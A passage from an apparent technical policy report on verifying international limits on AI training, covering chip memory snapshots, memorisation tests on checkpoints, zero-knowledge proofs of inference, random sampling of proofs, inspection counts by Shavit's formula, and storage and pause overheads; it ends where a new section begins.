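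A perfect match covers only the part of memory that the firmware hashed. With the model on four chips, each chip holds 35 gigabytes of weights and has 45 gigabytes left, mostly for the text it is processing. A prover could use some of that space for an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes what the model does, and the approved weights would still match. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an adapter might consist of two matrices of 8,192 by 16, which together hold 0.4 per cent as many numbers. To rule this out, the verifier would also have to check the program and the rest of the memory.

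### Should verification start with inference?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, centers on a training ban that allows inference. In the plan, the United States and China declare their computing facilities and pause new training runs while they negotiate longer-lasting rules. Verification starts with inference only, and verified training comes later. The group is far from certain of its plan. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the release, Larsen (2026) lists open questions about whether the plan is feasible or even desirable.

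*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses measures that would block training while leaving inference possible. Their main attraction is speed. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before anyone can copy them out in full. Another is to recompute the outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 per cent of the channel's capacity remains for hidden messages. According to the post, any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI speeds up their research. That exception is important because an agreement of this kind is partly meant to slow AI-driven research.

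Inference checks would also make a pause less disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes as a non-expert that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once the tools were ready, the data centres could switch back on.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into this approach. Training verification would let some training continue during a pause, for example below an agreed number of operations. If parties can verify only inference, they must either extend the ban when it comes up for renewal or allow training that they cannot check. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or propose rushing into verifying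 training, which is arguably harder.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, which the AI Futures Project published four months after Plan A, Lifland (2026) questions how much a pause in training would achieve by itself. Lifland argues that researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the pause, and that the unused improvements would build up into a "software overhang". These improvements could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumed, or leak to other countries. Lifland wants companies to report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and auditors to verify the reports. Matching weights would contribute little to such an audit, because an approved model has the same hash whether it is answering customers' questions, designing the company's next algorithm or writing practice answers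 for a model in training on hidden chips.

Plan A and Lui both treat inference checks as an interim arrangement, but they differ over how much to invest in training verification before that easier system is working.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Where training is legal, the verifier needs evidence about the data. Language models predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text outside their training data. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage is greatest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text, and then fades. A verifier that knows which data the prover claims to have used between two checkpoints can look for that pattern.

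Their measure compares the model's error, or *loss*, on one text *d* with its average loss on *held-out* texts, which come from the same dataset but play no part in training:

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*

Here *W* is the checkpoint. Suppose that before a segment, the average loss on held-out texts is 3.30 and the loss on one document is 3.28, so M, the difference, is 0.02. After the segment the two losses are 3.25 and 3.13, and M is 0.12. The rise of 0.10 suggests that the document was in the segment's data. Since results for single documents vary a lot, the test uses a sample of documents. The prover must not choose the held-out texts, because it could pick ones that support its claim. The protocol instead uses the last items in the data order that the seed determines.

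The test needs complete checkpoints, because a single shard can't predict any text. To connect the test to a chip's log, the prover could save a full checkpoint whenever the chip takes a snapshot. The trusted cluster could then check that the logged shard is identical to the matching slice of the checkpoint, and run the test on the whole model.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, had released the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through its data twice, but it weakened towards the end of training, as the step size shrank.

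To find out whether a prover skipped some of its declared data, the verifier looks at the texts with the smallest rise in M. The cutoff is set so that 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below it. Suppose that only 2 per cent of texts fall below it when the model has trained on them. If the prover secretly skips half of a segment, 6 per cent of the segment's texts will fall below the cutoff (half of 2 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). Dividing by the held-out share of 10 per cent gives a ratio of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a segment used in full. This ratio is an upper bound on the fraction skipped, so a high value is a reason to re-run the segment but doesn't prove that anything is missing.

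They then tried several kinds of false transcript on GPT-2:

| False transcript | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | Detects them: the usual peak is missing | None in the loss curve, which a careful cheat can keep smooth |
| Two different runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Detects the join: later checkpoints don't remember earlier data | A large jump in the weights |
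| 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data left out | Separates all three from honest training | A re-run would confirm the omission |
| One segment with 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent more data in the form of code | Misses both | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by a re-run |

The last row is the most troubling for an arms-control verifier, because secret training on forbidden data is an addition. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a text that the verifier doesn't know about. Re-running random segments and those with the largest weight changes should expose widespread or large additions. But a modest addition to a few segments would escape both checks, and a prover might also hide a larger one by secretly lowering the step size. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet find a planted backdoor or a handful of copyrighted texts.

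When run on 1 per cent of the data from each segment, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training. That is little enough for an auditor to screen every segment and re-execute only the suspicious ones.

Later work relies less on such traces in the weights. Liu and Sharma, for example, use step-by-step records of the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a memorisation measure but puts it inside a cryptographic proof. An auditor picks a text, and the trainer proves what loss its model has on that text without revealing the weights. A verifier could run this test on its own collection of code for breaking into computers. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had trained on the text or on copies of it, though some texts are easy to predict.

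### How a proof can replace a repetition

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. In training, these inputs could be the weights and the data. The prover supplies the claimed result, a proof and a commitment to the secret inputs, and the verifier's software accepts or rejects the claim.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a computation without repeating it, but matrix multiplication gives a simple case. Suppose the prover multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*:

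*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *C* = (19 22; 43 50)

To check the claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and treats them as a column *r*. It computes *Br*, which is (23, 31), then *A*(*Br*), which is (85, 193). *Cr* is also (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22 in *C*, the first number in *Cr* would have been 88, and the claim would have failed. When the verifier draws from a large enough range, a false product almost never passes. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, computing the full product takes 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes 50 million.

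With this shortcut, the verifier still sees all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems use related algebraic tests on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the numbers. Liang and colleagues handle matrix products this way and use lookup tables for the other functions in a language model. They also convert the weights to whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary chip arithmetic takes a lot of computation to express in a proof. The chip hashes the original bytes of a logged snapshot, but the proof is about the converted copy, so the prover would also have to prove that the two represent the same weights.

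### Proofs of training and proofs of inference

Training is much harder to prove than inference. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training runs for a long time, often uses random choices and carries its state from each step to the next. Garg and colleagues gave the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for a simple statistical model with about 1,000 adjustable numbers. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves full training steps of a neural network and combines the proofs of successive steps. On VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million weights in their version, each step took 882 seconds to prove, as Liang and colleagues report. At that rate, the 78,000 steps of the small image network in the Proof-of-Learning experiments would take more than two years to prove. ZKAudit, also from 2024, needed 328 seconds per step for a network of 3.5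 million weights. More recent work covers other methods, such as XGBoost, which builds collections of decision trees (*ZKBoost*, 2026).

Liang and colleagues reach far larger models by leaving out the training. Despite its title, their paper is about proving how well a finished checkpoint performs. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable values.
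2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts. The trainer can no longer adapt the model to them.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. They added up benchmarks of the individual operations rather than timing a complete proof. Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training was, because the proof contains no training step. For the same reason, the proof can't support a limit on training compute. A model trained with a hundred times the permitted amount could have an equally valid proof. The proof could support a rule about capability, such as a maximum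 score on a hacking test.

Using it for Choi and colleagues' whole test would take one A100 more than five days per checkpoint. One per cent of a GPT-2 segment is 4.9 million tokens, or 9,600 texts of 512 tokens, and each text takes 50 seconds. The auditor also sees the test texts, so the trainer would have to disclose that part of its data.

The largest model used in such a proof so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The proof used FlashProve, a system that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November 2026. FlashProve proves inference, meaning that a particular reply came from the particular model the provider committed to, but it does not prove how that model was trained. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against secretly substituted models and tampered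 replies, but adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. It first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. On average, proving took about 72 times as much work per accelerator as ordinary inference on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

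| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training of a simple statistical model | About 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Training of an image network | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | Training of an image network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Performance of a finished language model | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds for 512 tokens |
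| FlashProve, 2026 | A reply from a finished language model | 400 billion | 110 tokens a second |

FlashProve gives a verifier that enforces a list of approved models a second way to check compliance. A chip's snapshot shows which weights were in memory, while the proof shows which weights produced an output. An adapter hidden in spare memory would alter the replies without changing the snapshot's hash, but the prover could not produce valid proofs for the altered replies. However, proofs of replies would not reveal a separate computation whose results were never among the declared outputs.

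### Proving only a random sample

An overhead of 72 times would be ruinous if the prover had to prove everything. It doesn't have to if it commits to the inputs and outputs of all its work first and the verifier then picks a few items at random. If a proof costs *k* times as much as the computation, and the verifier challenges a share *f* of the items, the extra cost is *k* × *f*. A prover with *m* false items gets caught with probability

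1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If a data centre sets aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs, and proving a request takes 72 times as much compute as running it, the data centre can prove one request in 72,000. A prover that falsifies 166,000 requests then has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, while one that falsifies 1,000 has a 1.4 per cent chance. Those odds could be acceptable for a service that handles billions of requests, if each request is small.

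Before FlashProve, people who discussed this calculation usually assumed an overhead of about a million and disagreed about whether that was acceptable. At that overhead, the same budget covers proofs for one token in a billion, so a prover could fake about a billion tokens, on average, before being caught once. At a few bytes per token, a cheating prover could smuggle out only a few gigabytes, which optimists considered a small leak.

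The objection was that each new token depends on all the text before it, so having to cover 10,000 earlier tokens in the proof would multiply the overhead by another 10,000. Optimists replied that the prover could commit to the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, called *keys and values*, and then prove only the latest step. But a false step could hide information in those stored results too. In a large model, they take up roughly 30 kilobytes per token, so a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, enough for 15 copies of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. Ordinary training across many machines exchanges about that much data in 15 steps, so the leak would be of little use for it, but with methods that compress the updates, the same amount of data could cover many more steps.

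FlashProve weakens the objection that proofs take too much compute, since it proves the reply to a whole request at an overhead below 100. Sampling helps less with training, because a run has far fewer steps than a chat service has requests, and each step is enormous. Even if training steps could be proved at the same overhead of 72, which is a generous assumption, 5 per cent of the training compute would be enough for only 69 proofs in a run of 100,000 steps. Those proofs would have a 97 per cent chance of catching a prover that falsified 5 per cent of the steps, but only a 7 per cent chance of catching one that falsified 100 steps. The prover could instead prove smaller pieces, such as one chip's work on one layer, which would give the verifier many more random draws for the same compute. However, a cheat could then falsify a single piece of each step and compute the rest correctly.

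Sampling also assumes that the proof system has no mistakes. If its designers leave out an equation the computation must satisfy, a cheat can get the verifier to accept a false statement. Anthropic's team addressed this with a computer-checked proof that a reference version of the verifier accepts only statements covered by its security guarantee. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the published paper, the formal version and the working code all describe the same protocol, so people still have to compare them by hand.

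## How many snapshots and chip inspections are needed

The verifier can't physically inspect millions of chips. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect at random so that the sample very probably includes at least one used in a large forbidden run.

The number of chip inspections needed depends on the share of its chips that the prover uses for the run. If the prover owns 1,000 chips and uses 100 of them, a verifier who inspects one chip at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the run. Making 22 random inspections reduces that chance to just under 10 per cent (0.9²²). If the prover uses only ten chips, the verifier needs 230 inspections to reduce the chance to the same level.

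### The formula, step by step

The example is from Shavit's paper. A prover with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model of 280 billion weights in the style of Chinchilla.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Size of the run to be caught, in operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *C* | Chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
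| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each period | To be calculated |

1. **Chips in the run.** One chip performs *aT* operations during the run, so the prover needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, here 314.
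2. **Their share of the stock.** A randomly chosen chip took part with a probability of *H*/(*aTC*), here 0.314 per cent.
3. **The chance of a snapshot.** A chip takes *f* × *T*ₘ snapshots per period on average, here three. Because the moments are random, a chip may take none, with a probability of exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ). Here that is exp(−3), or 5 per cent, so a chip used in the run holds a snapshot with a probability of 95 per cent.
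4. **The chance that one inspection succeeds.** This is the product of the last two numbers: *q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ)), here 0.298 per cent.
5. **Repeated draws.** If the draws are independent, *n* inspections all fail with a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* gives *n* = ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*), here 771.
6. **Inspections per period.** The verifier spreads the *n* inspections over the *T*/*T*ₘ periods of the run, so it inspects about 63 chips every 30 days.

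Put together, the formula is

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

Step 3 is cautious because its formula uses a 95 per cent probability that a chip holds at least one incriminating snapshot, however long the chip has been in the run. Hashes stay in a chip's log, so the actual probability rises over time and reaches 99.8 per cent after two months.

When *q* is small, a 90 per cent chance of detection takes about 2.3/*q* inspections. That number depends mainly on the size of the run relative to everything the prover's chips could compute in a year, and hardly at all on how long the run lasts. The 100,000 H100s could perform 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, about 319 times the size of the run. Multiplying 319 by 2.3 and dividing by 0.95 again gives roughly 771 inspections.

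Shavit's table gives the number of inspections per year for runs of several sizes. A dash means the prover has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

| Run | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Inspections, 1,000 chips | Inspections, 100,000 chips | Inspections, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
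| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-style, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-style, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-style, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

The paper's caption has *T* = 30 days, but the figures match a one-year run with inspections every 30 days. In the worked example, a 30-day run would give 758 inspections a year instead of 771, so the error makes little difference.

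Raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of inspections required. One snapshot every ten days is a sensible rate. Taking snapshots ten times as often would reduce inspections by only 5 per cent, because nearly every chip in the run already holds one, and each snapshot interrupts training. Taking them a tenth as often would leave three in four chips without a snapshot in the first month, and the formula would then require 3.7 times as many inspections.

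### The calculation for today's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure they take from *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure is probably in H100-equivalents, a unit in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also attribute 1.12 million of the total, or 5.5 per cent, to China, which matches the share of the world's AI computing power that Chinese companies own according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

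The number of physical chips can be larger or smaller than the number of H100-equivalents. The sales listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* for the first quarter of 2024 add up to about 1.75 million chips but only 0.92 million H100-equivalents. Chips were much faster by the third quarter of 2026, when, according to the same source, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

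H100-equivalents are the more useful unit for the formula. If every owner replaced its H100s with half as many chips that were each twice as fast, a forbidden run would need half as many chips but the same share of the stock. In a mixed stock, a cheat could use fewer chips by choosing the fastest ones. The verifier can correct for this by making each chip's chance of inspection proportional to its speed.

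A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 3,170 H100s for a year, or 0.016 per cent of 20.2 million. With Shavit's other settings, the verifier must inspect about 15,400 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. The table repeats the calculation for the range of limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Size of run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections per year | Share of the stock | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
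|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 1.54 million | 7.6% | 1,540 |
| 10²⁵ | 317 | 154,000 | 0.76% | 154 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,170 | 15,400 | 0.076% | 15 |
| 10²⁷ | 31,700 | 1,540 | 0.0076% | 2 |

One of those proposals would also monitor runs above 10²² operations. A single H100 can complete such a run in 116 days, so random sampling would not help and the verifier would have to check almost every chip.

Shavit's own estimate was 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. It assumed a run of about 10²⁵ operations and a future world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That stock equals 30 million H100s, about 1.5 times today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so the same run would take about 154 inspectors today. Raising the size of the run tenfold reduces the number to 15.

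Shavit guesses that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That seems plausible if owners send the chips to a central site, but nobody has tried it. The estimate leaves out the work of checking the training transcripts behind the hashes.

Several of the inputs could be off by a factor of two or more. Shavit's H100 speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major AI companies. Chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a cheat could do the run with half as many chips, and the verifier would need about 30,900 inspections. But Shavit also assumes that every chip works at its full rated speed throughout the run. At 40 per cent of that speed, the prover would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 6,200 inspections would be enough.

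The stock is also growing quickly. Sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a verifier enforcing a fixed limit would need more inspectors every year. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites, some still under construction, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or roughly 27 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Taken at face value, these figures imply a world total of 44 million H100s, which would raise the number of inspections to about 34,000.

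The largest runs have been growing faster than the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take only about 3,100 inspections with the stock of 20.2 million. But better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. If the parties lower the limit to account for this, they will need more inspections for that reason too.

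Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so they would receive about 10,800 of the 15,400 inspections. Google alone owns roughly a quarter of that computing power and would receive nearly 4,000. Chinese companies would receive about 850, which would still give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁶ operations on their chips, because they own fewer chips and the run would use a larger share of them.

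### Spreading the run over time, chips or owners

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a prover avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but the longer run goes through more inspections. Suppose a prover uses 20 per cent of its chips for a run, every chip in the run holds a snapshot, and the verifier makes 11 inspections during the run. The chance of detection is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91.4 per cent. With a tenth as many chips, the run takes ten times as long. Each inspection then has a 2 per cent chance of success, but there are 110 of them, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98¹¹⁰, or 89.2 per cent.

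Shavit calculated this effect for runs that used up to 20 per cent of the prover's chips and lasted up to 100 times as long as planned. In every case, the chance of detection fell by less than 5 per cent from its original 90 per cent. The prover would gain little and might have to wait years for its model.

Alternatively, the prover could use more chips for less time, hoping that many would finish their part without taking a snapshot. Many would, but the total number of snapshots stays the same on average, and they are spread over more chips. A run of 3,000 chip-days, for example, produces about 300 snapshots in each of these cases:

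| Chips used | Days | Chance that a given chip holds a snapshot | Expected number of chips with a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 95% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 26% | 259 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 285 |

A random inspection is three times as likely to find a chip with an incriminating snapshot when there are 3,000 chips as when there are 100. This is because nearly every snapshot comes from a different chip when there are 3,000, while most come from chips that already have one when there are only 100.

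Shavit proves that using more chips for less time can never lower the chance of detection. Let *g* be the factor by which the prover shortens the run, and let *b* = exp(−*fT*) be the chance that a chip takes no snapshot during the original run. The proof has to show that

*g*(1 − *b*^(1/*g*)) − (1 − *b*) ≥ 0 for every *g* ≥ 1

The left side is zero when *g* = 1, so it's enough to show that it never falls as *g* increases. The derivative printed in the paper is wrong, because a factor of ln *b* is missing from its last term. With *x* = *b*^(1/*g*), the correct derivative is

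1 − *x* + *x* ln *x*

This expression is zero at *x* = 1. Its slope is ln *x*, which is negative for *x* between 0 and 1, so the expression decreases to zero over that interval and is never negative there. The theorem therefore holds despite the mistake.

Several owners could also share a run, and a government might order its companies to do so. Suppose that ten companies with 100,000 H100s each contribute a tenth of the 314 chips in Shavit's example. If the verifier makes its 771 inspections at only one of them, its chance of finding the run is about 21 per cent. Making 771 inspections at each company brings the chance back to 90 per cent. Shavit proposes treating all provers as a single owner of the world's chips, which is why the global calculation matters for an international agreement.

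### What the numbers assume

The calculation covers only registered chips, but a prover needs only 3,170 unregistered H100s to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in a year. Shavit thinks a register of new chips is feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient training chips. Governments would track the silicon from the factory through cutting and packaging to its final owner, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it.

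The chips to inspect have to be chosen at random. If the prover could predict the choice, it would run the forbidden training on other chips. The prover would also object if the verifier could steer inspections towards the machines it most wanted to see. The two sides could each commit to a secret number, reveal the numbers at the end of the inspection period, and use their sum to select the chips. Chips in the same server don't count as independent draws, because a large run normally uses whole servers. Examining all eight chips in a server reveals little more about whether the server took part than examining one.

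The formula also treats every snapshot from the run as conclusive, although the verifier still has to recognise a spoofed transcript. Suppose the inspections have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run, and the transcript test has a 90 per cent chance of catching a given forgery. If the prover uses the same forgery for every snapshot, the overall chance of detection is 81 per cent. If it has a forgery that always passes, more inspections won't help.

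The 90 per cent chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the permitted size. A snapshot taken before the run passes the limit cannot prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. The *H* operations in the formula are therefore only those beyond the limit. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and 15,400 inspections a year, the verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 2 × 10²⁶. The chance falls to about 68 per cent for a run 50 per cent over the limit and 21 per cent for a run 10 per cent over.

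Shavit considers this acceptable because a model's error falls only slowly with extra compute, so a developer gains little by going slightly over the limit. If the parties want a 90 per cent chance of catching runs of 10²⁶ operations, they can set the limit at half that and carry out twice as many inspections.

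## Storage, pauses and other costs

One snapshot every ten days adds very little overhead to a single chip, but a large training run uses many chips that have to wait for one another. Shavit lists three ongoing overheads: the training time lost to pauses, the storage for snapshots and transcripts, and the computing needed to check the transcripts. Nobody has measured these on a working system, so the figures here come from an illustrative worked example.

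In the example, a company uses all of its 100,000 accelerators to train a single model with a trillion weights. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, like the H100. Each copy of the model is split across 1,000 chips, so the cluster holds 100 copies and each chip holds a shard of a billion weights. At an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day. The example assumes that a training step takes about 20 seconds, the average that *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports at this scale at Meta.

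### How much the prover has to store

If every snapshot is a full copy of a chip's memory, the company has to store 800 terabytes a day. The hashes, at 32 bytes each, total 320 kilobytes a day.

Copying only the weights reduces the first figure to a fortieth. At two bytes per weight, each shard takes up 2 gigabytes and a day's snapshots 20 terabytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpointing system that stores frequent saves as differences from an occasional full copy. The company could store its snapshots this way if it could still rebuild the exact bits that the chip hashed.

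Removing duplicate snapshots saves little storage during training. At any moment, 100 chips hold the same shard, but they take their snapshots at different times, and the weights change at every step. The cluster takes about 2.3 snapshots per step from 1,000 different shards, so two snapshots match only about 12 times a day. In a cluster that runs a finished model, the weights never change, so removing duplicates leaves at most one copy of the model, or 2 terabytes.

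The company must also keep its own checkpoints. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoint sizes for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, which work out at 13 to 14 bytes per weight. Two of these bytes hold the 16-bit weight used in the calculations, and the other 12 hold the optimizer state, which consists of a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. A checkpoint of the trillion-weight model therefore takes up about 14 terabytes.

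Meta's system normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and only one copy of the model has to write its weights. At that rate, the company in the example would produce 605 terabytes of checkpoints a day. It needs only the latest checkpoint to recover from a crash, but it has to keep the older ones for an audit.

| What the company keeps | Per day | For 30 days | For a year |
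|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 320 KB | 9.6 MB | 117 MB |
| Snapshots, weights only | 20 TB | 600 TB | 7,300 TB |
| Snapshots, full memory | 800 TB | 24,000 TB | 292,000 TB |
| Checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 60 TB | 1,800 TB | 22,000 TB |
| Checkpoints every 100 steps | 605 TB | 18,000 TB | 221,000 TB |

The verifier will ask for very few of these files. Going by the global figures in the previous section, it needs to inspect about 76 of the company's 100,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁶ operations. Each chip takes about 37 snapshots a year, so the verifier would open fewer than 3,000 of that year's 3.65 million snapshots. But the company doesn't know which chips the verifier will choose, so it has to keep every snapshot. It could delete them after 30 days only if the verifier had already made its selection and agreed not to ask about older entries in the logs.

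Even so, storage costs much less than accelerators. Suppose, in round numbers, that a terabyte costs $50, including servers and spare copies, and that an accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. The cluster would cost $4 billion. Storing full memory copies for a year would cost about $15 million, or 0.4 per cent of the cluster's cost. Keeping every checkpoint would cost $11 million, and weight-only snapshots would cost less than $400,000.

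### Time lost to pauses

An H100 can send data to its host at 64 gigabytes a second, so copying 80 gigabytes takes 1.25 seconds. (Petrie and Aarne's figure of 128 gigabytes a second counts both directions.) Chips in a large run need one another's results, so one frozen chip can hold up all the others. If every pause stops the whole job and no two pauses overlap, the company loses 12,500 seconds a day, which is about three and a half hours, or 14 per cent of its training time.

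Copying is slower in practice. Salpekar and colleagues found that an accelerator took about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte from the host's memory, or about 17 gigabytes a second. If copying in the other direction is equally slow, each pause lasts 4.8 seconds and the company loses 56 per cent of the day to pauses. Maurya and colleagues cite earlier checkpointing systems that copied at only 1 to 6 gigabytes a second. Even at 6 gigabytes a second, one day's scheduled snapshots would require 37 hours of pauses, so the run would barely advance.

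The share of time lost also grows with the size of the cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have 1,000 pauses a day and lose 1.4 per cent of its time instead of 14 per cent. Shavit expects running costs to grow in proportion to the prover's total compute, but in a fully synchronised job the total chip time lost to pauses would grow faster, because with ten times as many chips, each chip would lose ten times as much time.

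The assumption that pauses never overlap is too pessimistic for many runs. The 100 copies of the model may need to exchange results only once per step. If two chips in different copies each pause for 1.25 seconds during the same step, the step finishes 1.25 seconds late, not 2.5. About 90 per cent of steps would contain at least one pause, and the total time lost would be about 6 per cent.

A better remedy is to freeze the chip only while it computes the hash. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds. Ten thousand such pauses would take up 0.3 per cent of a day. That is a lower limit, because computing the hash takes longer than reading the data. SHA-256, a standard hash function, needs roughly 2,000 simple operations for every 64 bytes. An H100 can do about 15 trillion such operations a second, enough to hash about 480 gigabytes.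 To reach this speed, the firmware would have to split the memory into many pieces, hash them in parallel and combine the results in a hash tree.

| What the chip does while frozen | Length of pause | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all its memory at 17 GB a second | 4.8 seconds | 56% |
| Copies all its memory at 64 GB a second | 1.25 seconds | 14% |
| Hashes all its memory at 480 GB a second | 0.17 seconds | 1.9% |
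| Copies only the weights at 64 GB a second | 0.03 seconds | 0.4% |
| Hashes only the weights at 480 GB a second | 0.004 seconds | 0.05% |

These figures leave out the time it takes to stop and restart the chip's programs. If the chip also has to wait for a receipt from the verifier's server, a round trip of 50 milliseconds, about twelve times as long as hashing the weights, adds another 0.6 per cent.

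Full copies take longer on newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second, but its link to the host is no faster than the H100's. Reading the whole memory still takes about 23 milliseconds, while copying it out takes 2.8 seconds. With 100,000 of these chips, the pauses for full copies would take up a third of the day. But a B200 does about twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so the company could do the same work with half as many chips. The pauses would then take up 16 per cent of the day.

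### Copying after the pause

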